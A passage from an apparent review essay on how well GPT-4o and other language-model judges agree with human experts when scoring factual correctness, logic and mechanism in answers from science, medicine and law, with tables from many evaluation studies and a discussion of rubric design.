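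Materials science provides better evidence that knowledge matters. In *MSQA*, Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) built 1,757 graduate-level questions from published papers. GPT-4o compared each long answer with a reference and rated it correct, mostly correct or incorrect. The researchers also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge of long answers.

GPT-4o accepted 46% of the answers written by Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, or 51% when Phi-4-mini could consult extracts from the papers. GPT-4o-mini accepted 92%, so it must have accepted more than four fifths of the answers that GPT-4o rejected. GPT-4o, but not GPT-4o-mini, detected an error in another model's answer, which described the compound Li₄SnS₄ as an anode material. Li₄SnS₄ is a solid electrolyte, which carries ions between a battery's electrodes.

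The critics would expect this, since a smaller model presumably knows less chemistry. But GPT-4o-mini also favoured long answers and accepted vague ones. In one case, the question was how a hydrogen bond affects the shape and stability of a particular molecule, and GPT-4o-mini accepted a general explanation of hydrogen bonding. It could have rejected that answer by comparing it with the question. Still, the result shows that GPT-4o-mini's favourable results in the previous section, which came mostly from mathematical questions, may not carry over to fields like chemistry.

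GPT-4o's record in *MSQA* is mixed. Its ratings matched those of human annotators in 77.38% of cases. Cheung and colleagues report that agreement was particularly high for answers rated correct, so it must have been lower for the rest, where the critics would expect problems. But the overall percentage does not show whether GPT-4o was too lenient or too strict with those answers.

The researchers counted answers that GPT-4o rated "mostly correct" as correct. For Grok-3, the best model in their test, GPT-4o rated 363 answers correct, 885 mostly correct and 223 incorrect. Most of Grok-3's 84.84% accuracy therefore comes from a category that allows slight inaccuracies.

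GPT-4o also helped write the reference answers in *MSQA*. It and two other models drafted answers from the papers, and GPT-4o then merged the drafts. Two doctoral students in materials science checked a sample and found that 92.86% of the answers were factually correct, relevant and coherent. That leaves some faulty references, and GPT-4o is poorly suited to detecting errors that it may have introduced itself.

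If missing knowledge is the main problem, a judge should do better when the prompt contains what it needs to know. The favourable results in *PRBench* fit this, since its judges had criteria written by experts. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found a similar contrast when it used GPT-5.4 to score, from 0 to 2, the answers of a chatbot that handles students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4's average was only 0.035 above the human raters' for whether the retrieved documents supported an answer, which it could check against the documents themselves, but 0.202 above theirs for whether the answer was correct. The Polish exam is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o over-rated the texts even though it had the correct analysis.

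### Disagreement without a clear direction

Several other comparisons show how often a judge disagrees with specialists, but not whether it is too generous. The weighted kappa that Ro and Abbasi-Asl report for GPT-4o on clinical trial criteria is one example. Studies of preferences have the same limitation, because a judge that picks the worse of two answers may have under-rated the better one rather than over-rated the one it picked.

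The 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues is an early and widely relevant example, although its judge was GPT-4. GPT-4o was one of the two models that wrote the answers, along with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their field:

| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, better answer overall | 64% | 60% |
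| Experts with each other, better answer overall | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts, more accurate answer | 56% | 80% |

In dietetics, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about accuracy 56% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. In mental health, however, it agreed with the experts more often about accuracy than about which answer was better overall, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakness on specialist facts. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian, its agreement on accuracy in dietetics rose to 67%, though the instruction can't have taught it any dietetics. Each field had only about ten accuracy questions, so the increase may reflect a change on a single question.

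The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist said a response was harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian called a claim about carbohydrates misleading. GPT-4 often overlooked such inaccurate or harmful advice, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers, which is the failure the critics describe. But GPT-4 explained each choice only after making it, so the explanations may not show what the choice depended on.

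*CLEVER* used GPT-4o as a fifth evaluator alongside four medical professionals. All five compared answers from GPT-4o and two medical models on tasks such as summarising patient records. For factuality in the summaries, the medical professionals preferred the smaller medical model in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. Kocaman and colleagues report a "significant discrepancy" between GPT-4o's ratings and those of the medical professionals, and suggest that GPT-4o may have recognised and favoured its own answers.

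This is weak evidence for the critics. Kocaman and colleagues are inconsistent about which model GPT-4o favoured, because they also write that it preferred the smaller medical model. GPT-4o also had to combine accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness in one ranking, with special emphasis on conciseness, so its ranking may have differed from the doctors' for reasons unrelated to facts.

The doctors' ratings weren't a reliable standard either. When they compared the smaller medical model with GPT-4o on factuality, the intraclass correlation for a single doctor was between −0.095 and 0.143, depending on the version of the coefficient, so the doctors hardly agreed. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which trained both medical models, although the doctors did not know which model had written which answer.

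### Judges that are harsher than people

A judge model does not always accept what it can't refute. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language-model judge marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Two of the researchers also marked them, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers, or about 3% of the wrong ones, and wrongly rejected 10.8%, or 15% of the right ones. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

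In the earlier formula, m was small and r was large, so the judge credited about ten too few correct answers in every hundred. The two researchers did not need legal expertise for this task, so the result doesn't show how the judge would compare with lawyers. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), which did use subject experts, found that GPT-5.4 was slightly harsher than the experts and that all the other judges were more lenient than them.

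GPT-4o can also be strict. On the full set of open questions in *LEXAM*, it gave Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers an average of 82 points out of 100, while two other judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, gave them 74 and 76. But it gave the answers of the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, only 11 points, compared with 18 and 25 from the other two. Without expert scores for all these answers, it is impossible to tell which judge was most accurate. Still, a judge that missed most of the errors in bad answers would be unlikely to be the strictest of the three on the worst ones, and a range of 11 to 82 is far wider than the five points that separated the Polish judgments. The Zurich prompt may have helped, because it told the judge to award points in proportion to how much of the professor's answer a response covered.

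## The view that the gap comes from the rubric

Other researchers attribute the gap to the instructions. If an expert scores "accuracy" by whether the pharmacology is right and the judge scores it by whether the argument is coherent, their scores will differ even if both apply their own criterion correctly. On this view, clearer criteria should narrow the gap without any change to the judge.

The two readings of "mechanism" are one example of this ambiguity. Another is the criterion Karp and colleagues called "analysis of the facts", which was mostly about logic. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language-model judges in medicine, concludes that a judge's apparent reliability depends on how researchers define the task, and that judges agree most closely with clinicians when the criteria describe something observable.

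Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the idea by removing parts of GPT-4o's prompt. The model scored answers to general tasks, such as following instructions and using tools, from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged its scores over five runs and compared the averages with human scores. They also measured agreement among the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores.

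| Prompt contains | Correlation with human scores | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 |

Removing the criteria reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the human scores more than removing the reference answer did, but its scores stayed about as consistent between runs. We would expect this if GPT-4o were applying its own interpretation of the question. Even with the full prompt, GPT-4o's scores differed considerably from the human ones, and a correlation can't show how much of that difference came from GPT-4o scoring too high.

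### Choices in writing a rubric

A judge can give one overall score or a separate score for each criterion. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, GPT-4o scored reasoning steps and recalled medical knowledge separately, each from 0 to 5. The two criteria still overlap, because the reasoning criterion includes whether the steps are clinically valid. In *Thomson* (2026), a judge that gave each legal answer a single overall score had a correlation of only 0.35 with four experienced legal experts.

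Splitting the score doesn't reliably improve agreement, however. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had GPT-4o score student essays and summaries in five ways. These are the weighted kappas with human scores:

| Method | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.443 | 0.167 |
| Separate score for each trait | 0.494 | 0.088 |
| Extract relevant parts, then score | 0.391 | 0.336 |
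| Checklist questions | 0.447 | 0.328 |
| RULERS | 0.712 | 0.415 |

Separate scores slightly improved the results on essays but worsened them on summaries. RULERS, the researchers' own method, did best on both. It turns the human rubric into a checklist once and uses that checklist for every text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which a script checks against the text. RULERS also adjusts the results to the human scale using 200 texts that people have already scored. The other methods had no such adjustment in this comparison, although Hong and colleagues report further tests in which the adjustment did not account for all of the improvement.

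The script can confirm that a quotation appears in the text, but not that the judge is right about it. Requiring the judge to cite evidence may still help with factual correctness, because it has to quote a false claim before deducting points and can't rely on a general impression. But the requirement doesn't help with false claims the judge fails to notice, since it has no reason to quote them.

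Asking the judge to reason before scoring seems to matter mainly when the rubric is poor. Yamauchi and colleagues found that when the judge had criteria and a reference answer, the correlation was almost the same with reasoning (0.666) as without it (0.664). Without either, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. They also found that describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five levels.

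There is more dispute about whether to use scales or yes-or-no items. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, three newer judges agreed with humans much better on two-level marks than on three-level ones. Their macro F1, an average of per-label scores that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit only adds ambiguity. But if all labels were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, so much of the difference could come from having fewer labels to choose from.

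*Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Gemini 3 Flash. On factual accuracy, which was not graded on a scale, the judge chose the right label in 87% of cases. On the graded criteria, it chose the exact level in only 38% to 58% of cases, though it was within one level in 85% to 93%. The paper warns that it had too few criteria of each type to separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. Ro and Abbasi-Asl found the reverse for GPT-4o, with much better agreement on a scale than on yes-or-no marks.

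A rubric can also list errors separately from merits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes SedarEval, a method in which some items add points for correct content and others deduct points for mistakes. This suits factual correctness because the judge has to look for errors as a separate task.

Finally, a rubric can give some criteria more weight than others, but weights can't correct a criterion that the judge scores badly. In the exam that Karp and colleagues used, legal provisions and the analysis of the facts carried 60 of the 100 points, and they account for 50 of the 51 points by which GPT-4o over-rated GPT-4.1's judgment. If the committee had given these criteria less weight, the gap in the total would have been smaller, but GPT-4o would have been no better at judging law.

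### A medical judge whose error halved

The most encouraging result for this view comes from *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation* (Krolik, Mahal and colleagues, 2024), which Genovese and colleagues describe in their review. The researchers built a GPT-4o judge to assess a system that answers clinicians' questions about patients' records. Staff with a background in medical transcription wrote 94 questions and correct answers from six patients' charts, and a clinician checked them. GPT-4o scored the system's answers from 0 to 3 on six criteria, and the researchers compared its scores with their medical team's.

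They improved the prompt in two stages. First they added ten answers that the medical team had already scored, with the team's reasons. Then they added guidelines, based on the team's feedback, about which information matters most in practice. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the two scores, whichever was higher:

| Criterion | First prompt | With examples | With examples and guidelines |
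|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Hallucination | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Medical correctness | 1.46 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Succinctness | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Overall, as reported | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

(The six errors in the middle column average 0.90, not 0.94.)

With the first prompt, GPT-4o's scores were much further from the medical team's on the two factual criteria than on coherence, but this difference almost disappeared with the final prompt. Most of the improvement came from the guidelines, which cut the error on medical correctness by 0.53 after the examples had cut it by 0.31. GPT-4o's medical knowledge was the same throughout, so at least part of the original gap must have come from what the prompt left out.

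The scoring levels may explain some of the error that remained. The levels for medical correctness are clear: harmful errors, concerning errors, benign errors and no errors. For completeness, the paper describes a 2 as "mostly incomplete", although it is the second-highest score. If the prompt used the same wording, that may help explain why completeness improved least and ended with the largest error.

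The first prompt was also a very weak baseline. Two raters who picked scores from 0 to 3 at random would differ by 1.25 on average, only slightly more than GPT-4o and the medical team did with that prompt. The final error of 0.62 is hard to interpret without knowing how the team's scores were distributed. If most answers earned a 3, a judge that always gave a 3 might have done as well.

The errors also don't show whether GPT-4o was too generous. In the one case that Krolik and colleagues describe in detail, it was stricter than the medical team, and probably right. The system had listed benzonatate, a cough medicine, among a patient's asthma treatments. The team gave full marks on all six criteria, while GPT-4o noticed the mistake and deducted a point on four of them. In the error figures, this disagreement still counts against GPT-4o. GPT-4o cited benzonatate even to explain the point it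 deducted for completeness, and didn't mention the asthma drugs that the answer left out. This looks like a halo effect, in which one impression affects several scores.

The result may not carry over to other settings either. Krolik and colleagues relied on a single human reviewer, and they acknowledge that a better experiment would use separate cases for developing and testing the prompt. The judge was also given the correct answer. Examples can make GPT-4o a worse judge, as they did in a study of patient-record summaries that Genovese and colleagues review. In a study of online counselling covered by the same review, however, detailed guidelines raised the average correlation between four judges and human raters by about 24%.

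### Whether more elaborate rubrics help

If a clearer rubric helps, a longer and more structured one might seem better still. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested this with five methods:

- A single rubric puts the task, the scoring levels and the response in one prompt.
- Metaprompting has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail.
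- A list of items has the judge make a separate yes-or-no decision on each required point and then adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. An algorithm sets the weights using artificial examples.
- Prompt optimisation has a program called DSPy revise the prompt to reduce the error on artificial examples.

The researchers used four sets of texts that people had already scored. PERSUADE contains school essays, and HarmBench contains responses to harmful requests, scored for how far the model complied. BioTAQ contains 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and TwistDNA contains records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Biologists with doctorates scored BioTAQ and TwistDNA. The researchers used the list of items for biology because it suits tasks with clearly defined points, and they used decomposition for the other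 texts.

This table gives GPT-4o's mean absolute error, adjusted for the length of each scale so that the four sets are comparable:

| Texts | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Decomposition or item list | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| HarmBench | 0.105 | 0.524 | 0.196 | 0.138 |
| BioTAQ | 0.131 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.283 |
| TwistDNA | 0.045 | 0.141 | 0.076 | 0.188 |

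The single rubric was best for GPT-4o every time, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. The next table covers all five judges. Each cell gives the error with the single rubric, then the lowest error with any other method.

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.125 | 0.105 / 0.138 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.152 | 0.146 / 0.149 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
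| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.131 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.122 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.128 | 0.114 / 0.116 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.045 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.137 | 0.133 / 0.153 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.052 |

Another method beat the single rubric in only five of the 20 cases. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest that the more complex methods may add noise or fit the artificial examples too closely.

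This counts against the rubric view less than it may seem to, because the single rubrics were already specific. People had written them for these tasks, and in biology they came with lists of up to 22 points to look for. The failures came mostly from having a model try to improve them. Some of these failures are odd enough to suggest a fault in a particular prompt. After prompt optimisation, four of the five judges had exactly the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188, which could happen if they all gave nearly every record the same score.

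The BioTAQ results offer the rubric view some support. With the single rubric, the judges' errors ranged from 0.120 for GPT-4.1 to 0.263 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the judges decided on one item at a time, the errors ranged only from 0.136 to 0.155. The weaker judges could apparently apply the criteria one at a time, but did so less reliably when given the whole list. GPT-4o had no such difficulty, and its error rose slightly when it judged items one at a time.

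### Separating facts, logic and mechanism

None of these comparisons used a rubric designed to separate facts from logic in a rationale. Park, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *ToxReason*, wrote one for explanations of how chemicals damage the liver, heart or kidneys. Their benchmark covers 193 chemicals. For each, it has a reference pathway that runs from the chemical's first effect on a protein, through changes in cells and tissue, to the damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, not GPT-4o, compares the model's explanation with this pathway and scores it from 1 to 10 on three criteria, plus an overall score:

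| Criterion | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Hallucination avoidance | Whether the explanation avoids inventing unsupported facts |
| Causal coherence | Whether each step follows from the one before, without jumps, contradictions or reversed order |
| Biological fidelity | Whether the terms, the relationships between events and the physiology are correct |

This is a good model for other rubrics because it resolves the ambiguity in "mechanism". The grapefruit rationale, for example, would score well for coherence and badly for fidelity.

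The criterion for unsupported claims is less clear in practice. In one example, the reference pathway runs from activation of a hormone receptor, through reduced fat burning, to a fatty liver. Qwen3-4B identified the receptor and the build-up of fat, but skipped some steps and added oxidative stress, inflammation and liver cell death. The judge gave it 4 for hallucination avoidance, partly because the reference did not mention these additions, although all three can occur in fatty liver disease. The judge was treating "unsupported" as "absent from the reference", so an explanation could lose points for a true claim.

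Park and colleagues don't report checking the judge's scores against toxicologists' ratings. Instead, they compared them with scores from an algorithm that measures how closely the steps of an explanation match those of the reference pathway, in the same order. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.837 with the algorithm's, and the biological fidelity scores had the lowest correlation, at 0.692. This suggests that the judge gives higher scores to explanations that follow the reference. The comparison can't show whether an expert would agree with the judge about a claim that the reference doesn't cover, and the researchers advise treating the scores as relative.

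### A vague criterion rewritten

The invented grapefruit rationale can show what a better factual criterion would change. Suppose the whole rubric is "Is the reasoning accurate? Score from 1 to 5." A judge could fairly give the rationale a 5 because its logic is sound, while an expert could give it a 1 because its pharmacology is wrong.

A claim-by-claim version might read:

1. Copy out each factual claim. If a sentence makes two claims, separate them.
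2. Decide whether each claim is true, false or impossible to verify. Do not assume that earlier claims in the rationale are true.
3. State the fact on which each decision rests.
4. Work out the score as 1 + 4 × (true claims ÷ all claims). If a false claim could lead to harm, the score is 1.

The last step of the rationale contains two claims, that the juice weakens the drug and that the patient may need a higher dose, so there are five in all. A judge that knows the pharmacology and one that believes the opening claim would mark them like this:

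| Claim | Informed judge | Misinformed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit juice speeds up the enzyme | False | True |
| A faster enzyme means less simvastatin in the blood | True | True |
| Less simvastatin means a smaller fall in cholesterol | True | True |
| Grapefruit juice weakens the drug | False | True |
| The patient may need a higher dose | False, harmful | True |
| Score | 1 | 5 |

The new criterion solves the interpretation problem. An informed judge that would have given a 5 for coherence now has to check the opening claim and gives a 1. The rule about harm is needed because a response with two true claims out of five would otherwise earn 2.6, a middling score for dangerous advice.

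Separating the claims can also lower agreement with experts. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that checks statements about patients against their records. It agreed with clinicians 92.7% of the time when it checked whole sentences and 88.8% of the time when it checked single claims. But 19.8% of the sentences were not valid statements to check, compared with 0.4% of the single claims.

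### Criteria without knowledge

The main objection to the rubric view is that a rubric can specify what to check but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to check it. The misinformed judge in the example follows every instruction and still gives full marks. Asking the judge to state the fact behind each decision won't help if what it states is false.

The option to mark a claim as impossible to verify helps only if the judge uses it when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Somebody also has to decide how such claims affect the score. The formula above counts them against the rationale, which reduces false acceptance but penalises true claims that the judge cannot verify.

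*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections. Ten judges, all newer than GPT-4o, marked 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, and could see the verified answer. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were false acceptances. A long prompt with detailed instructions and examples reduced this share to 52.4%, but accuracy hardly changed.

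At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 answers. With the minimal prompt, about 17 of these would be false acceptances and 4 false rejections; with the detailed prompt, about 11 and 10. The detailed prompt would almost remove the judge's over-rating from the average, even though the judge would be wrong just as often. This result needs some caution because Vaugrante and Hagendorff based most of the correct labels on agreement among the judges themselves, but it suggests that a rubric can remove the average gap without making the judge better at recognising false claims.

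Defenders of the rubric view can reply that the rubric could include the missing knowledge. With the criterion "States that grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme", even the misinformed judge would catch the error. The experts who wrote *PRBench*'s criteria did much the same. But such a criterion works for only one question, and somebody who knows the answer has to write it. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, needed 48,562 criteria written by physicians. A rubric of this kind also gives the judge much of the information that a reference answer would, so its success would support the critics who blame missing knowledge as much as those who blame vague instructions.

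## Whether GPT-4o judges logic and mechanism better than facts

To test this claim directly, both GPT-4o and experts would need to score the same explanations from biology, chemistry or medicine separately for mechanism, logic and factual correctness. No published study seems to do all of this. *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models* shows that the expert scoring is feasible, since it had experts rate immunology explanations separately for factual accuracy and mechanistic completeness. Park and colleagues wrote a suitable rubric for toxicology, but used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Fan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on law exams, and Cheung and colleagues did so on materials questions, but each answer received only one overall verdict, so these studies can't show whether GPT-4o judges one criterion better than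 another.

### An audit of biomedical protocols

The study that most closely addresses this question is *From Intention to Implementation* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024). It describes BioResearcher, a system that reads the literature on a biomedical question and writes a detailed protocol for investigating it by computer, including which gene data to download and how to filter them. GPT-4o scored the protocols on five criteria. To score correctness, it judged whether each step was free of factual errors, and to score logical soundness, whether each step came at a reasonable point in the sequence.

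Three domain experts then reviewed the judge's verdicts and its reasons for them on 18 protocols, all for the same research objective. A majority vote settled whether each verdict was right:

| Criterion | Judge's verdicts the experts found right | Agreement among the experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 91.1% | 0.66 |
| Level of detail | 88.9% | 0.92 |
| Structural soundness | 75.9% | 0.90 |
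| Logical soundness | 75.0% | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 71.3% | 0.95 |

The judge did worst on correctness, as the claim predicts, but only 3.7 percentage points worse than on logical soundness. BioResearcher's protocols averaged 34 steps, so these 18 would contain about 600 if they were typical. The gap would then amount to about 23 steps, a difference chance could easily produce. The judge did much better on completeness and detail, but neither tests logic. Even "logical soundness" here refers to the order of tasks, not to whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

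The audit also gives little evidence that GPT-4o is too generous about facts. Experts gave the same 18 protocols an average correctness score of 0.85, so at most 15% of the steps contained factual errors. GPT-4o misjudged 28.7% of the steps. Even if it accepted every faulty step, at least 13.7% of all steps must have been correct ones that it rejected. It therefore overstated the share of correct steps by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it may have understated it. Calling every step correct would have matched the experts more often than GPT-4o did.

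This calculation assumes that the experts rejected a verdict only when the verdict itself was wrong. They also reviewed the judge's reasons, so they may have rejected some correct verdicts because of a bad explanation. In that case, the judge made fewer real errors than the table suggests, and more of them could be false acceptances.

The design has other weaknesses. The experts saw the judge's decisions before giving their own views, which may have biased them towards agreeing. GPT-4o had also written the protocols. Luo, Shi and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's scores with those of three other judges in their main comparison of research systems, but the audit appears to cover only GPT-4o.

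### Separate scores in law, medicine and general knowledge

On the Polish exam that Karp and colleagues used, GPT-4o's marks for "flow of logic" were 3, 4 and 9 points out of 10 above the committee's for the three texts, an average of 53% of the scale. Its marks for legal provisions were 28 points out of 30 above the committee's for all three, or 93% of the scale. GPT-4o was closer to the experts on logic than on law, but its marks were far too high on both. In the medical study by Krolik and colleagues, its advantage on coherence almost disappeared once the researchers improved the prompt.

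Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusionist's Prompt*, found that GPT-4o and two human experts disagreed much more about the logic of answers than about their facts. The answers came from LLaMA-2, an older Meta model, and from GPT-4o, in response to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy. Some questions kept their original wording, and others were deliberately made convoluted. GPT-4o and the experts scored the answers from 0 to 10 for factual errors and for logicality. A higher factual-error score means more false content, and a higher logicality score means the answer fits the question better.

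| Answers | Factual errors, GPT-4o | Factual errors, experts | Logicality, GPT-4o | Logicality, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, original questions | 3.55 | 5.70 | 2.80 | 9.40 |
| LLaMA-2, reworded questions | 6.80 | 7.80 | 2.75 | 8.60 |
| GPT-4o, original questions | 2.40 | 5.60 | 3.52 | 8.90 |
| GPT-4o, reworded questions | 5.55 | 7.60 | 3.45 | 8.40 |

GPT-4o flagged fewer factual errors than the experts in every row, by 2.1 points on average, even though its prompt included the correct answers. This fits the suspicion that it gives too much credit for facts. But it was 5.7 points harsher than the experts on logic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it judged logic better than facts.

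The prompt instructs the judge to give a *higher* logicality score to an answer that refuses the question or doesn't address it directly, which looks like a mistake. A judge that followed this instruction would score direct answers lower than a sensible expert would. This is a simpler explanation of the result than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that language models have stricter standards of coherence than people do. The result is therefore poor evidence about GPT-4o's grasp of logic, though it is a good example of how a rubric can create a disagreement.

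The factual scores are easier to interpret, but they aren't fully comparable either. The experts chose verbal labels, which the researchers converted into numbers, while GPT-4o chose numbers directly. The conversion may explain why GPT-4o's over-rating in the table falls steadily as the answers get worse, from 3.20 points where the experts saw the fewest errors to 1.00 where they saw the most. In the Polish exam, by contrast, GPT-4o over-rated the worst text most.

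Other comparisons don't show a consistent order of difficulty. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* found that GPT-4o trailed the reasoning model o3-mini most clearly on citation, organisation and synthesis when judging clinical summaries, so its weaknesses were not confined to facts. *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images* found that another OpenAI model, o1-preview, agreed with individual anatomy experts more on factual accuracy (kappa between 0.63 and 0.83) than on whether an answer contained superfluous material (kappa no higher than 0.30), the reverse of the expected pattern. The rubric included textbook answers that o1-preview could use to check facts, but it had to make its own judgement about what was superfluous.

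### Errors of logic when the facts are in the prompt

If GPT-4o is a reliable judge of logic, it should do well when it needs no outside knowledge. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents*, tested this with simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

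GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, each wrote 90 explanations of which move they would choose and why. The researchers accepted either move. An explanation counted as incorrect only if it contained an error about the payoffs, such as assigning the wrong payoff to a move or treating 3 as higher than 5. Three people checked every explanation, and it counted as correct only if all three accepted it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged the same explanations. The table gives kappa:

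| Explanations by | GPT-4o and humans | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.044 | 0.555 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.159 | 0.301 | 0.31 |

GPT-4o agreed with the humans barely more often than chance on Gemini's explanations, and only slightly more on its own explanations. The humans disagreed with each other a good deal about GPT-4o's explanations, so no judge could have matched them closely there. But they agreed fairly well about Gemini's, and Claude agreed fairly well with them. Some of the errors were false claims about payoffs rather than bad inferences, but a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain why GPT-4o did so badly at finding them.

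GPT-4o was much more useful in another part of the same study. Mensfelt and colleagues had it translate individual statements from an explanation into formal queries, which a logic program checked against the payoffs. Together, they classified 84% of GPT-4o's explanations and 86% of Gemini's correctly. Kappas calculated from the published counts are about 0.58 and 0.61, far above GPT-4o's results as a judge. GPT-4o could apparently work out what an explanation claimed, but it was poor at checking those claims when it had to judge the whole text.

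Two features of the study limit how far this result generalises. First, an explanation met the human standard only if all three people accepted it, and only 37 of the 180 did. A lenient judge would therefore get a low kappa even if it agreed with one or two of the three people. Second, the study had no separate factual criterion, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would have done even worse on facts. It does show that we can't assume GPT-4o judges logic well.

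### Noticing an error and finding it

A judge can also reject a rationale for the wrong reason. In the grapefruit example, a judge might give a low score because it flags the true claim that simvastatin lowers cholesterol, and miss the false claim about the enzyme. Its score would match the expert's despite both errors.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured the two abilities separately in the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and several other models. One of its datasets has 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts, most with doctorates, checked a correct solution and a flawed one for each question. They edited most of the flawed solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. A model had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if so, identify the first error.

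GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error. This may be because the flawed solutions support a wrong answer, so a model that can work out the right answer can reject them without following their reasoning. This doesn't work when a rationale reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which is when researchers most need a judge of reasoning.

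Another of the datasets suggests how hard that case is. It includes arguments that correctly state whether a computer program works but give faulty reasons. Both models and people often missed the faults. In a set of 314 such arguments, a human programmer's description of the fault matched the reference description only 26.4% of the time. Recchia and colleagues note that the low agreement may partly reflect real ambiguity about what the fault is. They also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty to all the results on identifying errors.

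The flaws in these datasets include both false statements and bad inferences, so they can't show which kind GPT-4o finds harder to identify. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, isolated logical errors, although with newer judges. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step near the middle with a plausible version that didn't follow. In the first test, the judge saw the steps up to that point and decided whether the last one followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to locate the bad step, if there was one. The researchers also ran both tests on the intact solutions to measure false alarms:

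| Judge | Bad steps detected | Good steps flagged | Broken solutions flagged | Intact solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

If half the items were sound and half were flawed, GPT-4.1 would correctly judge 86% of single steps but only 67% of whole solutions. Most of the drop comes from flagging sound reasoning as flawed. The judges also often picked the wrong step as the error. Even o4-mini, the best at this, identified the exact bad step in only 68.0% of the flawed solutions, although it flagged 94.2% of them.

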